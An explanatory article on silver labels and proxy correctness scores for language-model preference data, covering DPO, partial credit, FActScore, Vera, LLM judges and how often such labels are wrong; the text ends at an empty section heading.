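# Proxy correctness scores as silver labels for preference data

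## What a silver label is and why it is used

A silver label is one that an imperfect automatic method produces for use when no trusted label is available. In training data for language models, it usually marks which of two answers is better. Suppose the task is to find the shortest path between two points in a network, and the correct length is 5. If one answer gives a path of length 8 and another gives 11, both are wrong, but a rule that measures the distance from 5 ranks the 8 higher. A developer can store that ranking and train a model on it. The example comes from *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether a model can improve by learning only from wrong answers.

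A gold label, by contrast, comes from the most trusted source, such as an answer key or a careful expert. The grader is whatever assigns the score or verdict. It can be a few lines of code, a suite of software tests, a trained scoring model, or a language model prompted to act as a judge (an "LLM judge"). Many graders output a proxy correctness score, a number that approximates how correct an answer is. Comparing the scores of two answers to the same question yields a preference pair, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The paths of length 8 and 11 form a wrong-over-wrong pair, while a path of length 5 paired with either would form a right-over-wrong pair.

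The main reason for using silver labels is cost. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) describes recruiting people to compare long answers as expensive and difficult, and an LLM judge as much easier to set up, although the LLM judges in that study had substantially different preferences from the human ones. Even academic studies can require many judgements. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares four training methods on five models against two baselines, with 500 pairs of answers each time, so a full human evaluation would have taken about 20,000 judgements. Yao and colleagues consider a harder case, in which experts are too expensive and even the best models are too unreliable to supply a correct answer.

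### Where the term comes from

Researchers used silver labels before the term existed. In language processing, they have long trained programs on text annotated by hand, the "gold standard", but this text has long been in short supply. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, wanted to train a program to find facts in text, such as which city lies in which country. The hand-labeled collection then in use held only about 17,000 examples. They took 1.8 million facts from Freebase, an online database, and treated sentences that mentioned both names in a fact as likely statements of it. This method, distant supervision, makes predictable mistakes. Freebase lists Nantes as a place in France, so a sentence about the Edict of Nantes helping the Protestants of France becomes a training example for "France contains Nantes", even though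 the sentence doesn't say that. The trained program still extracted 10,000 facts with a precision of 67.6%.

The word "silver" appeared in February 2010 with *CALBC silver standard corpus*, from a project that annotated biomedical articles. The project ran several taggers (programs that mark the names of genes, diseases, chemicals and species) over the same text and reconciled their output. In *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2010) offered the result as an alternative to gold standards, which took too much time and money. The first version of the corpus kept an annotation when at least two of four taggers agreed on it. It contained 1.1 million annotations on 100,000 abstracts, while hand-annotated corpora had a few thousand documents at most.

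Some of the same researchers soon used a small gold standard to improve the silver one. In *A Proposal for a Configurable Silver Standard*, Hahn, Tomanek and colleagues (2010) had one biologist annotate 3,236 abstracts, which they used to choose how many of five taggers had to agree. The best single tagger reached an F-score of 72% (a measure that combines precision with the share of true names found). Accepting every annotation made by any of the five raised this to 76%. When four of the five had to agree, 99% of the accepted annotations were right, but the corpus contained only 17% of the true names. Developers who keep only preference pairs with a large margin between the two scores face a similar choice between cleaner labels and more labels.

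A parallel line of work was called weak supervision. In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), a user writes several rough rules, each of which labels some of the examples and abstains on the rest. A statistical model then estimates each rule's accuracy from how the rules agree and conflict, without gold labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) built this into a working system whose models came within an average of 3.6% of the performance achieved with large hand-made training sets. *A Comparison of Weak Supervision methods for Knowledge Base Construction* (Soni, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2016) used the two terms together, describing the output of weak and distant supervision as "silver-standard" examples.

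Researchers have since applied the term to preference pairs. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained a scoring model on a few thousand gold preferences and used it to "silver-label" between 16,000 and 64,000 more pairs, depending on the task. Yao and colleagues call their ranking rule a "silver function". The meaning of "gold" varies in this literature, so it helps to check who or what assigned the label. In one of the *D2PO* experiments, the "gold" preferences come from GPT-4 scores, and in some recent test sets the "gold" labels come entirely from language models.

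### How preference pairs train a model

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

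Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

The older way to use this formula has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which is a network that gives each answer a score, so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. They then train the policy (the language model they want to improve) to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started:

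$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes this drift.

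Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model can drop out. The policy that solves the problem above has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

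Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a question, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

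$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ ("loser"). The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts. $h_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the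 policy could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss has no term for whether the chosen answer is correct, so it treats the pair (8, 11) the same way as the pair (5, 11). The size of the score margin also has no effect unless the developer uses it to select or weight pairs. Because the loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, it does not change if both become half as likely, and the probability they lose can go to any other answer, including the path of length 5. A policy could therefore learn correct answers from pairs that contain none, but the loss does not guarantee this. If a silver label ranks a pair in the wrong order, training raises the worse answer's probability relative to the better one's.

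Reinforcement learning can also use a proxy score directly, without any pairs. The policy writes an answer, the grader scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with the same penalty for drifting. The size of the score therefore matters. In ordinary DPO, all the grading is done before training begins, but here the grader must score answers the policy writes during training, which may be quite unlike the answers used to check the grader. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty, which keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. *D2PO* uses pairs but also grades during training. Its scoring model ranks two new answers from the current policy, the policy takes a DPO step on that pair, and new gold preferences are added at intervals to keep the scoring model up to date.

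### Training, testing graders and measuring policies

One use of silver labels is to train a policy. *TUR-DPO* (2026) uses an LLM judge to produce these labels for mathematics and question answering. It samples four answers to each question, ranks them with the judge, and pairs the top answer with a rejected answer that is almost as likely under the reference model. People labeled 200 examples per domain to calibrate the judge.

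Silver labels can also be used to test another grader. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test set of paired records of AI agents using software tools. Three LLM judges scored every record from 1 to 5, the median score decided which record was better, and a further judge had to confirm the order. They called the resulting labels gold and used them to test reward models and other LLM judges. Two people checked 291 of the pairs, and their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.86). Because this figure measures how well the two people agreed with each other, it is better evidence that the pairs have a clear answer than that the panel's labels are correct. *BabelJudge* (2026) needs no panel. It deliberately damages a good answer and labels the original as better, which is reliable as long as the damage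 makes the answer worse.

The remaining use of silver labels is to measure a policy after training or to compare finished models. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks commercial models, relies on LLM judges for part of its index. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' documents and spreadsheets for version 4.0 of the index and declared a win, loss or tie, and the company computed chess-style ratings from the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also lists a coding test that combines software tests with an LLM judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 in place of human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, and corrects them with real votes on a tenth of the comparisons.

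These jobs are best kept apart, because a single proxy can end up doing all of them. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the same scoring rules provide one set of training labels, determine how often the LLM judges ranked a pair correctly, and measure how wrong the trained model's remaining errors are. When the labels that train a system are also used to measure it, a high score may only mean that the system has learned to imitate the labels. The biomedical project met this problem early, when it invited outside teams to annotate its silver corpus. *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) reported that the two best entries, with average F-scores of 86% and 85%, had both trained on that corpus, while the four taggers that had created it scored between 67% and 76%. The high scores showed that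 the two entries reproduced the corpus's consensus well, but were little evidence that the consensus was right. Measuring with a different grader and adding a small human check reduces this risk somewhat. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* takes its training labels from a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and measures the result with an LLM judge, and human raters agreed with the judge on the direction of all six comparisons they checked.

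### Proxies with and without a reference answer

Some proxies require the right answer. For example, a grader needs a puzzle's solution to count how many blanks a model filled in correctly. Other proxies work without one, such as a trained model's estimate of how plausible a statement sounds, the number of times the same answer appears among repeated samples, or an LLM judge's choice between two answers. A developer can even assume that the larger of two models wrote the better answer. Scoring a biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports is an intermediate case, since it requires a trusted text but no reference answer.

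The path example is a little unusual because two wrong answers can be ranked without the answer key. A valid path of length 8 is better than a valid path of length 11, even if we don't know that the shortest is 5. We need the answer key only to tell that 8 is wrong, or how wrong it is. In most tasks, even the ranking requires the key, and two incorrect solutions to a puzzle look equally good without the correct one.

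Only a proxy that needs no reference answer can help where no answer key exists. A developer who has a key could simply build pairs that prefer right answers over wrong ones, so partial credit is mostly useful for simulating the harder case. Yao and colleagues did this openly. They chose tasks with known answers, sampled ten answers to each question, deleted the correct ones and had language models rank the rest. They set the proxy scores aside to check the rankings. *D2PO* uses artificial tasks for a similar purpose. In one of them, the true reward is the number of words from a fixed list of 30 that appear in the text, so the researchers can always measure the policy's true performance.

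The simulation lets researchers count a grader's mistakes, but only on questions that somebody could already answer. A grader may do worse on problems that experts can't solve either. Yao and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, noting that their set-up does not fully reflect the tasks they designed the method for, which lack clear correct answers.

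## How scores are computed and turned into preferences

Yao and colleagues used four proxy correctness scores in their main experiments: two forms of partial credit, a fact-checking score for biographies, and a plausibility model for commonsense questions. A score can put a pair of answers in the wrong order if it leaves out something relevant.

### Partial credit

Knowledge Crosswords is a multiple-choice puzzle with three blanks and a list of constraints. Its score is simply

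$$p(a \mid q) = \frac{\text{number of correctly filled blanks}}{3}$$

One puzzle has three blanks: a film directed by Julien Temple, an actor, and a film featuring Jason Alexander, with music by Miles Goodman. The actor appeared in both films. The solution is *Earth Girls Are Easy*, Damon Wayans and *Blankman*. An answer with both films right but the wrong actor scores 2/3, and one that also gets the first film wrong scores 1/3. Wrong answers can only score 0, 1/3 or 2/3, so at least two of any four wrong answers must tie.

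The grader scores only the option a model picks. One solution to this puzzle got full marks for picking the right option, although it named the wrong director and, in writing out its choice, put *Earth Girls Are Easy* in both the first and third blanks. A careful solution with one slip that led to a wrong option would have scored lower. Counting correct blanks is also only one way to measure how close an answer is to the solution. An answer with only the third blank wrong scores 2/3 and one with the first two wrong scores 1/3, though each breaks three of the five constraints.

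For shortest paths, the score is

$$p(a \mid q) = 1 - \frac{|w_a - w_{gt}|}{w_{worst} - w_{gt}}$$

where $w_a$ is the length of the path in the answer, $w_{gt}$ is the length of the shortest path and $w_{worst}$ is the length of the longest path that visits no node twice. If $w_{gt} = 5$ and $w_{worst} = 15$, a path of length 8 scores $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$ and a path of length 11 scores $1 - 6/10 = 0.4$. The denominator doesn't affect which of the two wins, but it does affect the gap. If the longest path had length 35, the same answers would score 0.9 and 0.8.

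A shorter path can come from worse reasoning. Suppose a network has four nodes, S, A, B and T, and these edges: S–A (length 1), A–B (1), B–T (3), A–T (10), S–B (4) and S–T (8). The shortest path from S to T is S–A–B–T, with length 5, and the longest is S–B–A–T, with length 15. One model uses the right method but misreads the 10 as a 1. It answers S–A–T, which has length 11 and scores 0.4. Another model ignores the lengths and picks the path with the fewest edges. It answers S–T, which has length 8 and scores 0.7. The label correctly identifies the shorter path, but it ranks the two answers in the wrong order for a developer who wants to teach good reasoning. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that rules like these can fail to account for the reasoning steps.

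The absolute value in the formula creates another risk. If the grader uses the total given in a model's answer instead of adding up the edges, a claimed length of 4 scores 0.9, even though no such path exists.

Partial credit can sometimes be assigned without knowing the solution. For chess puzzles, Yao and colleagues scored each move by the win rate that the chess engine Stockfish predicted for it. Partial credit can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

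### FActScore

A biography has no single correct version to compare with. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed breaking it into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and calculating the share that a trusted source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[\,\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a\,]$$

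Here $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of atomic facts in the text $y$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the source, usually Wikipedia. The automated version works as follows:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 each.
2. For each fact, a search program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
3. A second language model reads the passages and the fact and answers "True" or "False".
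4. The score is the share of facts marked true.

One variant adds a check to step 3. It hides each word or word piece of the fact in turn, estimates from retrieved text how likely the hidden piece is, and accepts the fact only if it passes both this check and the original one.

To validate the method, Min and colleagues hired freelancers to label the facts in biographies that three systems had written about 183 people. Where two freelancers labeled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) later repeated the comparison with openly available models. The table gives each checker's average score for each system, in percent.

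| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval (2023) | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with retrieval and the extra check (2023) | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemma (2025) | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Olmo (2025) | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2 points, but only when the best checker is picked for each system. The LLaMA checker is off by 10 points on PerplexityAI, and the ChatGPT checker is off by 7 on ChatGPT's own biographies. The ranking is more reliable, since every checker in the table puts the systems in the right order. In a wider test on ten models, Lage and Ostermann found a correlation above 0.99 with the original scores, although their own scores were much lower, with GPT-4 at 50 instead of 73, for example.

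Averages over many biographies, however, are not the best test for preference labels. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but a preference pair depends on the scores of two particular texts. When Min and colleagues checked single facts, the ChatGPT version's F-score for spotting unsupported ones was 88% on InstructGPT's biographies but only 66% on PerplexityAI's. Most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support. Other versions accepted the statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

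*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared human scores for individual biographies with scores from three newer methods that also split a text and check the pieces. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on the method and the model behind it, and the average error was 8 to 10 points. If two biographies score 0.80 and 0.84, the 4-point gap is smaller than the average error, so the label could easily favor the wrong biography.

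All these comparisons use support from Wikipedia as the standard, which is not quite the same as truth. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators judge 786 facts by searching the whole web. FActScore agreed with the majority on only 70% of them. For instance, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore rejected the claim because Flaherty's own page doesn't mention it. A biography that adds true details from elsewhere can therefore score lower than one that leaves them out.

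The choice of source can also change how systems rank. *VeriScore* is a later metric of the same type and one of the three in the *TriQua* comparison. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked its biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article. For training methods that produce long responses, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The paper also found that *VeriScore* gives credit for supported claims that are irrelevant or repeated, so padding can raise a score. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) retested five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with one another and were biased against heavily paraphrased text.

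FActScore measures precision and ignores omissions, so a text with five safe, correct facts scores 100%, while one with 36 correct facts out of 40 scores 90%. It also gives every fact the same weight. Yao and colleagues show two biographies of the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, with scores of 0.836 and 0.925. The lower-scoring one has serious errors, including an invented conviction in the 1990s, but it reports that he won the 2022 election and took office in January 2023. The higher-scoring one leaves this out and describes him as being held in a federal prison. Yao and colleagues count a biography as correct if it scores above 0.9, so the second one passes, although few readers would call it correct.

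### Vera

Commonsense questions often have no reference text to check answers against. One question in COM², the commonsense test that Yao and colleagues used, describes a man who buys a gift for a woman and picks her up at the airport, and asks what she would want to do after both events. They scored the options with the model from *Vera* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which reads a statement and returns a plausibility between 0 and 1. The model scored "says thank you" highest, followed by "is shocked", "go out to eat" and "rest".

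Vera needs no reference answer when it scores a statement, but its training used a great many. Liu and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. They turned existing questions and answer choices into statements, which gave about 400,000 statements from 19 datasets. Each multiple-choice question became a group with one true statement and at least one false one.
2. They took true statements from two commonsense databases and made false ones by swapping in random subjects, for about 6 million statements in all. For some of the question datasets, a small language model supplied extra wrong answers.
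3. They trained a language model with about 5 billion parameters on the database statements first, since these were more numerous but noisier, and then on the question statements.
4. They rescaled the output on held-out data, so that statements with a score of 0.8 would be true about 80% of the time.

Training minimized a weighted sum of three losses. One treats each statement as a separate true-or-false problem. Another pulls together the model's internal representations of statements with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The remaining loss compares the statements in a group:

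$$\mathcal{L}_{mc} = -\log \frac{e^{z(x_*)}}{\sum_c e^{z(x_c)}}, \qquad s(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $z(x)$ is the model's raw output for a statement, $x_*$ is the true statement in the group, $s(x)$ is the final score and $T$ is the rescaling constant from step 4. With two statements in a group, this loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss for a preference pair. Dividing by $T$ changes the size of the gaps but never the order.

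Vera chose the right answer 85.5% of the time on benchmarks whose training questions were used to train it, and 81.7% and 83.4% of the time on two sets of benchmarks that were not used in training. Liu and colleagues collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT and wrote a corrected version of each. Of the statements Vera marked as false, 91% were false, and it marked 74% of all the false statements as false.

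The paper lists nine of the pairs with their scores, and Vera ranks two of them the wrong way round. It gives 0.86 to the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day and 0.48 to the claim that this is impossible. It also gives 0.80 to the claim that one can draw a diagonal in a triangle and 0.28 to the claim that this is impossible. The claims in each pair differ only in "possible" and "impossible", which fits the paper's warning that Vera is not very robust to negation or paraphrase.

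Vera's accuracy figures measure how well it separates true statements from false ones. A wrong-over-wrong pair requires ranking two false statements, but Vera's training gave all false statements the same label, so it was not trained to score one as less wrong than another. The COM² questions also combine several events, and Liu and colleagues say they did not train Vera for long, compositional input. Yao and colleagues limited the problem by using only two subsets of COM², on which they found Vera's scores more accurate.

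### Methods that need no reference answer

The simplest reference-free method counts how often an answer recurs. If a model answers the same question $m$ times, the score of answer $a_i$ is

$$sr(a_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

Suppose six attempts at the path problem give lengths of 11, 10, 8, 8, 11 and 8. The answer 8 scores 3/6 and 11 scores 2/6, so attempts that give 8 are preferred to those that give 11. But if the model often misreads the same edge, most attempts may give 11, and the preference is reversed. The method also requires answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for biographies.

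Another method uses the probability that a model assigns to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). The negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid q) = -\sum_{t \in a} \log p_t$$

and the answer with the lower value wins. This requires access to token probabilities, which commercial providers often restrict. Because the formula is a sum, it favors short answers. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an NLL of 2.1. An answer of 60 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has an NLL of 3.1 and loses, although the model was more confident at every step. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes this, but a fluent mistake can still be more probable than a clumsy correct answer.

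A model's probabilities can also express a verdict on an answer. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, show a language model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is suitable, and compute

$$p'_{yes} = \frac{p_{yes}}{p_{yes} + p_{no}}$$

from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first word. They sample four answers to each question and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers gets 0.67, and a copy with one wrong line gets 0.35. The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Garg and colleagues replaced the mathematics prompt with one chosen at random, a Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics pairs fell from 56% to 21%.

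#### Pairwise judging with order swapping

An LLM judge that compares two answers may favor whichever comes first. Yao and colleagues therefore ask twice, with the order reversed, and combine the verdicts:

$$f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(PC(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) - PC(a_2 \succ a_1 \mid q)\big)$$

$PC$ is 1 if the judge picks the answer it reads first and −1 if it picks the other. If the judge picks $a_1$ in both orders, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - (-1)) = 1$, so $a_1$ is the chosen answer. If it picks the first answer in both orders, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$, and the pair is dropped.

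This can remove a lot of data. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders on 60% of pairs, Llama 3 8B on 29% and GPT-3.5 on 13%. A judge that flipped a coin would be consistent half the time, so the two lower figures point to a strong position bias and not just uncertainty. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer passes the test every time, even when the extra text is wrong.

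#### Scoring in batches

Yao and colleagues also had a judge grade the correctness of each answer with a whole number from 0 to 5, and used that grade directly as the score. The judge received five answers to the same question at once and briefly explained each grade. Grouping answers lets the judge compare them but makes the prompt longer. Yao and colleagues tried batches of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and chose 5, although its advantage over 1 and 10 was small once they kept only pairs with large score gaps.

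Grading answers in batches can also introduce errors. If a question has more than five wrong answers, some pairs combine grades from different prompts. A mediocre answer may get a 4 when graded with four terrible ones, while a slightly better answer gets a 3 when graded with better ones, so the mediocre answer becomes the chosen one in the pair.

#### Length as a baseline

To see whether these methods beat something trivial, Yao and colleagues also preferred the longer answer every time:

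$$f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \mathrm{sgn}\big(\mathrm{len}(a_1) - \mathrm{len}(a_2)\big)$$

The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The rule favored longer answers because they may contain more of the steps toward a solution, but it did no better than chance. For biographies, it may favor the less accurate answer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute the drop to the model running out of facts it has learned well.

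### From scores to labels

The simplest label is the sign of $d$, the score of $a_1$ minus the score of $a_2$. A threshold can remove pairs with small gaps:

$$f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \mathrm{sgn}(d) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,|d| > M_m\,\big]$$

Yao and colleagues set $M_m$ so that a fixed percentage of pairs remains. M50 keeps the 50% of pairs with the largest gaps, M10 keeps the top 10%, and M100 applies no threshold. Ten wrong answers to one question make 45 possible pairs, so even M10 leaves an average of about 4.5 per question. Because the thresholds are relative, M10 keeps a tenth of the pairs even if every gap in the dataset is tiny.

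Ties are common when a judge can only give whole numbers. Garg and colleagues found that scoring from 1 to 5 often gave both answers the same grade, which is one reason they use a probability instead. Yao and colleagues leave tied pairs out of the training data but count them as errors when they measure a judge's accuracy. This explains why GPT-4o's scores were right on 39% of pairs with no threshold, which is worse than guessing, but on 64% with M50 and 71% with M10. For example, if 40% of pairs tied and the judge ordered 65% of the others correctly, the measured accuracy would be $0.6 \times 0.65 = 39\%$. Some of the apparent benefit of a threshold therefore comes from removing ties that would have been left out of the training data anyway.

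A preference with a large score gap can still be wrong. In the nine pairs from the *Vera* paper, the two reversed pairs have gaps of 0.38 and 0.52. Vera correctly scores the claim that a cube has six faces above the claim that it has eight, but by only 0.24. A threshold of 0.3 would discard that pair and one other correct pair but keep both reversed ones, raising the error rate from 2 in 9 to 2 in 7. We can't tell from nine hand-picked examples how often this happens, but they show that a threshold helps only if a grader's mistakes tend to have small gaps.

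A recent method treats ties as useful information. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, score the beginning of a mathematical solution, or prefix, by how much it helps other models finish. For a small "student" model $s$, the gain from prefix $p$ on problem $x$ is

$$g_s(x,p) = q_s(x,p) - q_s(x,\varnothing)$$

where $q_s(x,p)$ is the student's success rate when it continues from the prefix and $q_s(x,\varnothing)$ is its success rate from scratch. If a student solves a problem 30% of the time alone and 50% of the time with the prefix, the gain is 0.2. Zhou and colleagues normalize the gains and average them over several students. They need an answer key to decide which attempts succeeded, but nobody has to label individual steps.

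Success rates from a limited number of attempts are noisy. With 16 attempts and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so a small difference between two prefixes means little. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare prefixes only within the same problem and adjust the required margin to how reliable the difference is. They discard pairs on which the students disagree about the direction. The other pairs get a label of "preferred" or "tied", and the loss for both is

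$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,t \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-t)\log(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\,\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores that the trained model gives the two prefixes. The target $t$ is 1 if the first prefix is better, 0 if the second is better and 0.5 for a tie. With a target of 0.5, the loss is lowest when $\Delta = 0$, so a tied pair teaches the model to score the two prefixes equally.

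This process produced 280,000 pairs from 20,000 solutions. Some pairs compare an earlier and a later cut in the same solution, while others compare prefixes of similar length from different solutions, so that the model can't rely on length alone. The gain can still be misleading, because a prefix that reaches a useful intermediate number by a faulty argument may help the students more than a sound but slow start, and would then be preferred.

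## How often the labels are wrong

Researchers measure how often a grader's labels are wrong by comparing them with labels from a more trusted source. The result depends on which answers the grader judges and on the trusted source, which can also be wrong.

### Ranking wrong answers

Yao and colleagues tested wrong-over-wrong labels directly. Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered the questions in four tasks, and the same three models then ranked the wrong answers, including their own. The reference was each task's proxy score, described above. On average, the labels matched the reference on 55.3% of pairs, little better than chance. The best method used GPT-4o's grades from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps (M10). It matched the reference on 70.9% of pairs, so about 29% of its labels were still wrong.

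The table breaks down the accuracy of this method by task and by the model that wrote the answers, in percent.

| Answers written by | Knowledge Crosswords | Biographies | COM² | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 79.5 | 53.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 58.6 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

GPT-4o was much less accurate at ranking its own answers (52%) than the other models' answers (71%), with the four tasks counted equally. Its 40% on Knowledge Crosswords appears to rest on only about ten pairs, but without that task its accuracy still fell from 67% to 56%. (The paper puts the drop at 21.1%, and at 19.7% for pairwise judging, which seem to be relative changes.) Question difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop. GPT-4o may get mainly hard questions wrong, and any judge would struggle with those, but on the same three tasks Gemini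 1.5 Flash ranked GPT-4o's answers correctly 66% of the time and Llama 3 8B 60%.

Part of the threshold's apparent benefit comes from removing ties. GPT-4o's accuracy was 39% on all pairs and 64% on the half with the largest gaps (M50), so it must have been about 15% on the other half. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of those pairs were probably ties. Moving from M50 to M10, where ties matter less, raised accuracy by only 7 points.

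GPT-4o judged pairs with 56.2% accuracy, which rose to 62.4% after dropping the pairs on which it contradicted itself when the order changed. The same check removed most of the pairs judged by Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, but raised their accuracy only from just under 50% to between 53% and 54%.

Judges ranked answers more accurately when the answers differed more. In Knowledge Crosswords, where Yao and colleagues added correct answers for comparison, accuracy averaged 69.6% when one answer had three more correct blanks than the other, 63.6% for a difference of two and 51.8% for a difference of one. These averages are somewhat too low because they include settings in which ties count as errors. But GPT-4o's M10 labels were also unreliable for close pairs at the bottom of the scale. They were right on 87% of pairs with two correct blanks against one, but on only 53% with one against none, so a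 large gap between the grades helped little when both answers were mostly wrong.

Accuracy was also lower on harder tasks. The method that had reached 70.9% fell to 54.1% on a wider set of graph problems and on chess puzzles. Judges that were better at solving a task tended to be better at ranking its wrong answers, although the correlation was only 0.28 across all tasks. Both results are discouraging because silver labels are meant for problems that the best models can't reliably solve.

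Some of these errors may come from the reference, since FActScore and Vera also rank some answers in the wrong order. Researchers can correct an accuracy figure for this if they know how often the reference is wrong.

### Pairs with one correct answer

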